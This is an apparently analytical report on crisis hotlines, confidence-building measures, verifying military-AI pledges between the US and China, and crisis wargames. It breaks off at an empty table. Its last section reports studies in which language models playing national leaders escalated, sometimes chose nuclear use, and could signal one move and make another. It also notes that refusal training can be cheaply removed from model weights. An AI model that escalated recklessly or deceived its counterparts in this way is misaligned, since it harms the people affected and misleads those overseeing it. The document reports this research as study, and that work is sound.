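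The Institute for Security and Technology judges that the military hotlines between India and Pakistan have worked well, under strict procedures, even though each side often doubts what the other tells it. The two countries' leaders have also had a line since 1989, but RNZ's *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back* calls the absence of a trusted line between them a major barrier to calming a crisis. The Institute says governments have "chosen to politically shut themselves off" from lines that worked, and better technology will not solve that problem.

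### A ceasefire without a thaw

The best case for the measures is the 2021 ceasefire between India and Pakistan. After their operations chiefs talked on the hotline, the two armies announced on 25 February 2021 that they would stop firing across the Line of Control. India had counted more than 5,000 violations there in 2020, but after the announcement the firing almost stopped. Clary (2024), in *The 2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire*, calls it the most enduring confidence-building measure between the two countries since 2016.

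India and Pakistan stopped firing across the Line of Control in 2021 because both governments wanted the shooting to stop, and the hotline gave them a way to arrange it and to sort out stray shots before anyone replied. Indian troops had been facing Chinese troops in the Himalayas since the previous spring, so India had good reason to want one quiet border. Better relations can hardly explain the ceasefire, because neither country had an ambassador in the other's capital and they had not settled anything about Kashmir. The text of the agreement doesn't explain much either, because the two sides had already agreed to a ceasefire on the same line in 2003. The firing began again after the attack of April 2025, when the two governments no longer wanted the same thing.

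India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear sites through every crisis since 1992. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* warns that either state could drop such measures with little penalty, which makes it more significant that the exchange has lasted. Ling (2012) offers a possible reason in *Confidence-building measures*, which models a state's choice between sending notices that its rival could exploit and sending none and risking an accident. In the model, notices last and carry real information when the harm from accidents outweighs the temptation to exploit the notices.

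### The two Koreas

North and South Korea have opened and closed their hotlines so often that their history is close to an experiment. In *Hotlines between Two Koreas*, Boo and Moon (2021) count 50 lines since the first in 1971, including one between the leaders. They also count seven occasions when North Korea shut lines down, for a total of 12 years. They find that the lines ran smoothly when relations were good and stopped working when relations worsened.

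North Korea cut its hotlines with South Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in 1976, after talks failed in 1980, after South Korea imposed sanctions over the sinking of a warship in 2010, and after defectors sent propaganda leaflets north in 2020. In most of these cases, a crisis or quarrel led North Korea to cut the lines. Someone who found that crises cluster in periods without hotlines might therefore wrongly conclude that the lack of hotlines caused them.

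Boo and Moon still think the lines have prevented clashes from growing. Their main example is a naval battle in June 2002 that killed six South Korean sailors and 13 North Koreans. Almost at once, the North sent a message through the two intelligence services saying that the clash "was not deliberately planned or intended". It blamed people of lower rank and expressed regret, and the fighting went no further.

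The message could have been a lie, since the North gave up nothing by sending it, and Boo and Moon themselves describe the attack as a surprise and obviously aggressive. But the North was telling Seoul that its leaders did not want another clash, and this gave a South Korean government committed to reconciliation a reason to hold back, though it might well have done so anyway.

Their other example is less convincing. In September 2020, while the military lines were cut, North Korean sailors shot and killed a South Korean official who had drifted across the sea border. Boo and Moon write that working lines could have prevented his death. But by their own account, the line between the intelligence services was probably still open, and the sailors apparently shot him under Covid-19 rules. Both men were also close to the government that had opened many of the lines. Moon had advised the president,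 and Boo became the defence ministry's spokesman.

### The agreement of 2018 and its collapse

In September 2018 the defence ministers of North and South Korea signed the Comprehensive Military Agreement, which set up buffer zones on land and at sea, banned military flights near the border and removed some guard posts. 38 North's *The Failure of the 9/19 Comprehensive Military Agreement* (2024) calls it more symbolic than practical, because a demilitarised zone and a sea boundary already kept the two forces apart. The agreement also didn't specify who should deal with violations. It left out the role of the American-led United Nations Command, which supervises the 1953 armistice, and South Korean commanders were often unsure whom to ask. 38 North still thinks the agreement helped somewhat to regulate the North's behaviour.

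The breakdown began outside the military agreement. Pietrewicz (2026), in *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy*, dates the decline in relations to February 2019, when a summit between Kim Jong Un and President Trump failed and Pyongyang concluded that talking to Seoul would not get it a deal with Washington. The agreement lasted more than four years after that, during which Seoul counted 17 explicit violations, according to The Asia Business Daily. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, the South suspended the agreement's ban on flights, which critics had long said severely limited South Korean surveillance. The North abandoned the whole agreement a day later. Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent balloons full of rubbish over the border.

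The agreement survived the decline in relations in 2019, which suggests that it did more than reflect them. It seems to have slowed the decline, or at least given both sides a reason to delay an open break, but could not reverse it.

The hotlines followed the same pattern. DW reported that the two leaders exchanged letters and reopened the lines in July 2021. In April 2023 the North stopped answering the twice-daily routine calls. *Inter-Korean military hotlines go unanswered for three days* (Ji, 2023) recorded the first weekend of silence. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung, who wants to restore the 2018 agreement, said that every channel was cut, including emergency hotlines (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026).

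On 21 September 2026, mines injured three South Korean soldiers south of the border. Seoul said the North had planted them, and Pyongyang denied it. By then the two governments were answering each other mainly through public statements. On 23 October the South proposed talks on restoring the military hotlines and on where the border runs. Some of the 1953 border markers have disappeared, and a South Korean official quoted in ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026) warned that troops on each side act on their own idea of the line. South Korean troops may therefore fire warning shots at North Korean soldiers who think they are building a fence on their own side. North Korean commanders see such shots as a provocation, and Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, has called them one. North Korea fired ballistic missiles a week after the South proposed talks.

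The crossings then fell without help from a hotline. The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) gives the South Korean military's figures as about 20 in August, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in the first four weeks of November. The North may have finished some of its fences or stopped work for the winter. If Pyongyang had accepted the October offer, both governments could have credited the restored lines with cutting incursions by two thirds.

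### What the statistics can show

Few researchers have tested these measures across many pairs of states. The closest thing to a proper test is a study of ceasefires. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) examined how long peace lasted after wars and addressed the selection problem, the objection that agreements only reflect how likely war already was. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each point, given that it has lasted until then. She controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, the balance of power and other factors affecting the prospects for peace.

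Peace lasted longer where agreements were stronger. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted. In her later book, *Peace Time*, Fortna also finds that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep. This pattern, the second row of the table above, would make agreements look worse than they are in a crude comparison.

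A small change in yearly risk adds up over time. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of renewed war were 10% a year, peace would survive a decade about 35% of the time, and at 5% a year it would survive about 60% of the time.

Fortna's result is evidence that the content of an agreement matters, but it applies only loosely to hotlines. The states she studied had just fought each other, and peacekeepers or a demilitarised zone do far more than a telephone. The joint commissions are the closest parallel, since they resemble the yearly meetings at which American and Soviet admirals reviewed incidents. Statistical controls also cannot capture leaders' private intentions, and leaders who mean to keep the peace may be the ones who accept strong terms.

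*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to count the measures themselves. It lists 303 measures among 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006, including 187 treaties between two states. It has 5,959 observations, each covering one pair of rivals in one year. Each measure has a grade from 1 to 5 for how costly a signal it sends. A single exchange of information gets a 1, the Incidents at Sea Agreement a 3 and NATO a 5. The grades reflect how well the measures should work in theory, so they aren't evidence that the measures did work.

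Their rules for collecting data show why this work is hard. The data include only published, formal agreements, each dated from its signing and most with no recorded end. These rules would miss an unwritten arrangement between two armies and would treat the 2018 Korean agreement as still in force. The data also wouldn't show whether anyone answers hotline calls. Bernauer and colleagues assume that rivals who often break agreements will sign few of them, which is hard to reconcile with the cases of India and Pakistan or the two Koreas.

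Even with better coding, the data would contain too few wars to show whether hotlines prevent them. Suppose that rivals without a good hotline stumble into war through miscalculation once in every 1,000 of these rival-years, that a hotline halves the risk, and that half the years in the dataset have one. The data would then contain about three such wars without a hotline and one or two with one, a gap that chance could easily produce. Researchers can get around this by counting smaller incidents, which are more common. Ling did so for the 1972 naval agreement 40 years after it was signed, in what he describes as the first quantitative test of whether it reduced dangerous encounters.

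### Do safety measures encourage risks?

Some Chinese strategists reportedly fear that a hotline would embolden the United States to patrol more. If a measure cuts the danger of each encounter by a share s, the total danger rises only if the number of encounters grows by more than s / (1 − s). If a hotline halves the danger, encounters would have to more than double, but if it cuts the danger by only a tenth, growth of just over 11% is enough. A measure is therefore most likely to backfire when it has little effect but commanders trust it enough to patrol more.

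There is some evidence that governments use hotlines to make attacks safer. In September 2016, after Indian soldiers raided militants across the Line of Control, India's operations chief called his Pakistani counterpart to say that India planned no more raids. The Americans also called Russian officers to warn them before striking a Syrian air base in 2017. A government that can make such a call may find it easier to order the strike.

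India's strikes have grown from a raid near the Line of Control in 2016 to bombing in 2019 and missiles deep into Pakistan in 2025, but no new hotline appeared in those years that could explain the escalation. Better weapons and public anger at home are likelier causes, as is India's discovery each time that its previous strike had not led to nuclear war. Pakistan's new nuclear weapons, rather than a hotline, probably emboldened the planners of Kargil, who counted on them to keep India from widening the war.

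Korea offers a cleaner test of whether hotlines make commanders reckless. If they do, commanders should have become more careful once the lines were cut. In the autumn of 2026, while every inter-Korean line was down, North Korean soldiers kept crossing the border and South Korean soldiers kept firing warning shots. The South's Joint Chiefs of Staff told The Korea Times that their procedures for incursions had not changed.

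Expecting another country to step in may tempt governments to take risks more than having a hotline does. BASIC's *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (2024) lists "outsourcing escalation control" among the sources of India's and Pakistan's confidence that their crises will stay limited. American diplomats helped end the fighting in 1999, and the US government says it did so again in 2025. Leaders who expect American help can escalate a little further before they call each other, which will put them in danger if the United States is one day too busy to intervene.

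## Signalling intentions about military AI

Most of what states might want to tell each other about military AI concerns software and procedures inside guarded buildings, so a rival has to look for indirect evidence. For example, if a government promises to keep AI out of its nuclear decisions, its rival cannot directly observe whether it keeps that promise. Compliance with the 2021 ceasefire between India and Pakistan was easier to check, because officers could hear every day whether the other side was firing.

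### What a rival could check

A government might want a rival to believe that no AI decides whether to use nuclear weapons, that the drones in a particular fleet have limited autonomy, that engineers have tested a system thoroughly, or that a system did something strange without anyone ordering it.

| Message | What the rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decides on nuclear use | Published laws and orders, crews at their posts, exercises in which people pass on launch orders | How far those people rely on software |
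| The fleet's autonomy is limited | What drones do when they lose radio contact | A more autonomous mode that operators have not switched on |
| Engineers have tested the system | Test ranges, sea trials, published standards | The results, especially the failures |
| Nobody ordered this act | Whether the owner stops similar systems, and whether its other forces move | The orders themselves |

The claim that nobody ordered an act is the easiest to back up, because a rival can watch what the system's owner does next. Suppose a Chinese drone boat rams an American ship by mistake, and China then keeps every boat of that type in port for two weeks. Keeping them there would set China back much more if it had meant the ramming to open an attack, because it would then need the boats at sea. The signal is weaker evidence against harassment, since a navy that wanted only to damage one ship could ram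 it and then keep its boats in port without losing much.

A state could also prepare evidence before anything goes wrong. Sun Chenghao, who replied to Sisson in the Brookings exchange, proposes detailed logs that sort an AI system's failures by type. A rival would suspect that its opponent had written a convenient log afterwards, but the opponent could address this with a fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the number, and with a suitable method nobody can work back from the number to the file. If a navy gave its rival the fingerprint of its drones' command log every evening, it could hand over one day's log after a collision and let the rival recalculate the number. A match would prove that the log had not changed since that evening, but the log could still be incomplete, because an officer might have given the order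 by telephone.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

An inspection stays informative for about as long as it takes to break the rule it checks. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the work, so a count of silos in March is a good guide to the number in April. But operators can load new software onto a drone in minutes, so an inspector's approval of the software could be out of date within hours.

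Even a serious promise is weaker when the rival is unlikely to notice a breach. Suppose a state would gain 2 by breaking a limit and lose 10 if caught. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing an extra missile base, the expected loss from cheating is 9, so the state keeps its word. If the rival has a 5% chance of noticing a change in software, the expected loss is 0.5, so the state cheats. The penalty would have to exceed 40 to stop it.

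Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival would have to establish that the American systems it knew about lacked the ability or tendency to do so, and that there were no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Devices built into chips might enforce limits, but could take several years to develop. Software that steers a drone can run on far less computing power than the systems they discuss, so it would be easier to hide.

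Proof can also help an attacker. To show that a drone can't fire without its operator's approval, a navy might have to explain how the drone asks for it, and a rival could then learn to jam or imitate the request. Colin Kahl, in another reply to Sisson, therefore suggests that the United States and China share their principles for testing military AI and documents about the testing process, but no code. Shoker and colleagues mention options that reveal even less, such as naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability.

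Some of this information is already public. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so governments can refer to known testing practices without exposing a classified programme. It also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so agreements have time to shape systems that will be changing for years. This is a fair answer to the worry that any agreement will soon be obsolete, but it does not help when an operator can remove a limit in minutes.

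### Four kinds of costly signal

If a rival can't inspect the software, a state might reassure it by doing something that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by doing. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of these costly signals to AI. James Fearon had described tied hands and sunk costs, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added instalment costs and reducible costs.

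A government could tie its hands with some of the public commitments that CSET lists, such as policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test AI models. A law would be a stronger commitment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal operations, which the Pentagon could not drop by rewriting its own rules. A government could fake such a commitment with a loose definition or a secret waiver. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, although they cite a survey experiment in which fear of public punishment made assurances credible.

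CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI. Such investments are probably the easiest military signal to imitate, because a state planning an attack also wants weapons that work and would build the facilities anyway. Patell and Guest also raise the problem seen in the signalling game, that an aggressor will give up at least as much to be trusted as a peaceful state will.

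Instalment costs fall due later, often every year. CSET suggests long-running verification of AI systems as an example. An army could also keep paying officers to do work at missile control posts that software could do more cheaply, though it could fake this signal by training the officers to approve whatever the software recommends. Patell and Guest warn that leaders and their aims change, so evidence about one government may be little help in judging the next. Regular payments have an advantage over a single gesture here, because a rival that sees the next government still paying has fresh evidence.

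A state pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them, depending on what it does later. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which repay their cost only in a war and so show that it is ready to fight. Reassurance requires the opposite, an expense that the state recovers only if peace lasts. CSET proposes investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret. A navy might accept slower targeting software because it is interpretable, and recover part of the cost through fewer accidents. But it could show the interpretable version to visitors and install a faster one before a war. Patell and Guest describe a purer form of reducible cost, in which a state hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. They consider this one of the more promising signals, though governments have little experience with it and somebody would still have to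 detect a breach.

Hardware may be a better signal than any of these. A patrol boat with no gun or missile launcher cannot open fire, whatever software it runs, and a photograph shows whether it has one. Drones with too little fuel to reach the rival's coast would be reassuring for the same reason. Shipyards could fit launchers later, but that would take days or weeks, and the rival might see the work by satellite.

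States also send signals about AI without meaning to. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American power. On a panel recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Helen Toner of CSET described reactions to a report by an American commission on AI and national security. The commission had recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But several readers told Toner that the report seemed extremely favourable to autonomous weapons, because they had focused on its chapters about adopting AI quickly. A Chinese reader could have the same difficulty today, since the Pentagon's chief, quoted by ARI, has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed".

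### The workshop measures of 2023

At a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, participants looked for measures that would give rivals more information about AI models without limiting the models. They focused on foundation models, which are large systems that developers can adapt to many tasks, and expected companies to carry out many of the measures. Shoker and colleagues sort the measures into six groups.

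| Measure | Possible military version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Asking who or what caused an act | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Reporting near misses with drones or warning software | States have not agreed what counts as an incident, and reports reveal flaws |
| System cards, which describe a system's uses, limits and test results | Publishing what a drone is for and how its operators might over-rely on it | A state may exaggerate or understate, and its rival can't check |
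| Content provenance and watermarks | Marking official messages and videos | Forgers can remove watermarks or add false ones |
| Joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises | Practising an incident with an invented system | Tests of real systems expose weaknesses |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Comparing how well models refuse to help terrorists make weapons | Export laws restrict some of the data |

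The measures for authenticating messages would be the easiest for armed forces to adopt. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. If two governments had agreed beforehand how to authenticate a leader's statement, they could dismiss such a forgery without revealing anything about their weapons. Cryptographic records of a file's origin would be safer than watermarks, which are easier to tamper with. Kahl has since proposed that the United States and China agree on ways to verify voice and text messages, and promise not to use AI to fake official communications between them.

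System cards would help less between rivals, though outsiders could compare a weapon's behaviour with its card. In 2021 a United Nations report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat, and specialists disputed the description. A card explaining how the drone normally selected targets might have narrowed the disagreement. But a government that had used the drone illegally would have a strong reason to publish a misleading card.

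Incident sharing has worked in aviation, where airlines all want to avoid crashes. Rival armies share that interest only up to a point, because each could exploit the other's malfunctions. They could exchange the time, place and outcome of an incident and leave out the cause. Shared tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests suit companies better than armies, since a rival would learn almost nothing from them about how a general will use a weapon.

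Experts outside government have taken up several of these ideas since 2023. Kahl wants the two countries to agree on categories of AI failure and to notify each other of exercises that involve drone swarms. American and Chinese experts also wrote parallel lists of definitions so that each side would know what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list. Apart from agreeing on an incident channel in September 2026, the two governments have mostly issued declarations.

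### What governments have promised

The United States published its rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 update as the first major one. At the CNAS panel, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute called the original publication an important step towards transparency, even though the United States was heavily criticised for going first.

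People can disagree about what a published rule requires. According to RSIS (2026), the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement" in the use of force. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, describes it as mandating human involvement whenever AI-based systems engage a target. But Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and experts keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Horowitz's reading fits the words better, since "appropriate" leaves room for a weapon that selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that attack. The dispute is partly about what counts as involvement, because INSS also mentions the people who design a system and the commanders who authorise its use. A Chinese analyst trying to work out what the United States has promised could therefore find expert support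 for either reading.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out a further gap in the directive, which covers weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. A commander who approves the software's top-ranked option might have very little influence on the outcome.

In February 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other states could endorse. Because the declaration is political, it creates no legal duties. Shoker and her co-authors saw it as a framework to which governments could add more specific measures.

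In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, replying to Sisson, called this a valuable precedent because the two countries had agreed despite their rivalry. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, quoted by AsiaOne, also considers it important, but notes that both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

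A country can keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons even if its leader relies on an AI system's assessment. A president might have seven minutes to respond to a reported attack and only one screen, showing an AI system's estimate of a 98% chance that the attack is real. If the president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce them. Leaders are unlikely to want such a machine, so even an aggressor can disavow it without giving up anything it wants. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A useful safeguard might require that officers can see the satellite and radar data separately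 before anyone briefs the president.

### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his words, and he described the agreement in three ways:

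- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different rules. The first would require a person to take part whenever a drone boat's software decided to change course. The second would let the boat steer itself but require a person to remain involved throughout a major attack. The third would let a general start the attack and leave the software to choose every target. None of the three defines being involved, and only the first would clearly cover a single drone firing a single shot.

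The Chinese wording is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi urged both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. These statements are compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi's remarks, as EconoTimes reports them, concern AI as a whole and do not mention military operations. Trump said at the summit that he opposed global rules on AI.

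Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. After a disputed attack, Washington might appeal to Bessent's first version, and Beijing might reply that it had agreed only to something like his third.

### The red lines that Sisson and Jiang propose

Two months earlier, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang had tried to make more precise proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

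Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. AsiaOne explains her reason: an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes the AI hotline and protection for civilian infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

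Both versions still allow a person to order an attack on the rival's nuclear command. To know whether an intruder in that network had crossed a red line, officers would have to work out who had authorised it, and its code would rarely show this. In 2025 Kahl suggested a simpler pledge, that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all. Investigators would need to show only that the intruder used AI and came from the other country, though that is still hard. A ban on all interference, by people or software, would be even easier to check, but governments that want to be able to disable a rival's missiles in wartime may refuse it.

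Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. If an officer approved 400 targets in 20 minutes, or one every three seconds, one government might call that control while the other called it a formality. Sun Chenghao argues that a government must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person only gives symbolic approval.

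People can also defer to a machine even when they have time to object. In 1988, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian but, according to Shoker and her co-authors, he trusted the cruiser's identification system more than his own judgement and didn't pass on his assessment.

A definition would have to specify what happens when the person does nothing. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. If an armed boat's radio fails just as it detects a threat, the boat holds its fire with a human in the loop but may fire with a human on the loop, because nobody has told it to stop. Sun would accept either arrangement for nuclear command and for choosing human targets, so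 even his fairly strict proposal leaves this question open.

The two countries might also agree on what the person must be able to see and how long they must have to decide. They would have to be careful about publishing exact times, because an attacker could exploit knowing that a boat waits up to a minute for approval before returning fire.

### Are promises worth making if nobody can check them?

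A sceptic would say these promises are not evidence of intent, since peaceful and aggressive governments can make them equally easily. They could also do harm if a government that believed them became less watchful.

Promises may still constrain the governments that make them. At the CNAS panel, Michael Horowitz said that the United States rarely likes to say it won't do things, which suggests that officials expect to feel bound by what they say. Vignard argued that a government can also use its own public declaration to press others to make one. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) uses human control as her example of an emerging norm, a standard that states gradually come to expect of each other. If a government declined to repeat a promise that all the others had made, its rivals would have reason to ask why.

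A promise can also give each side grounds to complain about the other's conduct. American and Soviet admirals could argue over the vague phrase "well clear" at their yearly reviews because they knew which ship had approached which. The United States and China have much less to discuss under their pledge on nuclear decisions, because neither would see the other break it until it was too late for a complaint to help.

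Pledges about encounters between forces are more promising. Kahl proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. Suppose both countries accept this and a Chinese drone boat then fires on an American one. Washington cannot inspect the boat's software, but it can ask who authorised the shot. If Beijing names an officer, it takes responsibility for an attack. If it says nobody did, it admits that its safeguards failed, and Washington can reasonably ask it to withdraw similar boats until it finds the fault. Without the pledge, Beijing could say that the boat had followed its programming and that no rule required a person to authorise the shot.

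The pledge could also make a government less honest about malfunctions. If Beijing expected Washington to treat every malfunction as a broken promise, it might say nothing or claim that an officer had ordered a warning shot, and Washington would then mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The two governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing that a malfunction is not a breach if the owner reports it within a few hours and withdraws the system.

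## Experiments: how people and AI models handle signals in a crisis

If an autonomous boat fired on a rival's vessel and its owner blamed a malfunction, the rival would have to decide whether to believe that explanation. There is no clear historical case of this. Crises in which states did use a hotline, such as the Six-Day War, each happened only once, so nobody can say how they would have gone without it. Researchers, however, can run the same invented crisis many times and vary whether a message is sent and whether a person or a machine sends it.

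### What an experiment can test

If players are chosen at random to receive a message, they are on average no friendlier or more cautious than the rest. Any difference in their behaviour then probably comes from the message. Historians can rarely draw that conclusion about a real agreement. Researchers can also use experiments to study events that have never happened. Nuclear strategists have long used games because they have no nuclear wars between states to observe, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

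Players in these experiments know that nobody will die. They have no voters to fear, and the team playing China is often American. The experimenter also decides how desperate the situation is, and a harsher scenario will produce more wars whoever is playing. Experiments are therefore more useful for testing whether a message raises or lowers the chance of retaliation than for estimating how often real leaders would retaliate.

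### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia might have responded more harshly the second time because the jet had a crew, or because it was growing impatient.

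In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave groups of national security professionals the same crisis, in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft. He randomly varied whether groups were told that the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, and each group then wrote a response plan. Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of Lin-Greenberg's talk at Boston University, reports that every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, while no team that lost a drone did. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

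Lin-Greenberg expected the loss of a drone to cause less anger than the loss of a crewed aircraft, and to give officials less reason to weaken the rival or defend their country's reputation. His example is Iran's downing of a $130 million American drone in 2019, after which President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone." The wargames support the CNAS idea that attacking an uncrewed vehicle is a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Lin-Greenberg also warns that leaders send drones more readily than crews, so confrontations may become milder but more frequent. His games had people shooting down a drone, so they don't show how officers would react if a drone did the shooting.

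A crew also makes a threat more convincing. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that some officers in wargames, choosing between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, sent the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams wanted to send both. A 2020 wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* also suggested that crewed systems may deter better. This fits the theory of costly signals, since a bluffing government would hesitate to risk a crew. But the officers in the bomber games were not Chinese or Russian, and Military Times asks whether officers from those countries would respond the same way.

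### When a machine sends the signal

Players in the RAND wargame could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used this choice to signal resolve. The systems' speed also led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. These findings come from a single wargame with no comparison group, so they point to possible risks but don't establish how likely those risks are.

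A leader might also automate a threat on purpose. A threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, a computer would carry it out anyway unless it was programmed to weigh the consequences. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. If that is right, a government that promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons gives up a bargaining advantage, so rivals have some reason to take the promise seriously. Any government still has a good reason to make that promise, because an automated system could malfunction.

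Other experiments have varied what players know about technology. In early 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, using players with at least ten years' experience, and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. The games varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI, with no observable effect on the players' strategies. A small trial can easily miss a moderate effect, but the result gives little support to the hope that rivals would behave more calmly if they knew more about each other's AI.

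*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a much larger wargame, with 580 players, to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who trusted their ability to hack the rival's systems were more dangerous, because they planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Vulnerability also encouraged players to delegate or automate launch decisions. A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command might therefore reduce both the temptation to attack and the pressure to automate.

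Most experiments on accidents have surveyed the public. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is some evidence that Chinese and American citizens think about such errors in similar ways. But the survey did not ask whether they would believe a rival who blamed an accident on an autonomous weapon.

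### AI models as national leaders

Researchers have also put large language models in the place of leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models play wargames. All five escalated unpredictably. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

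In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, signalled what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. He counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

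| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
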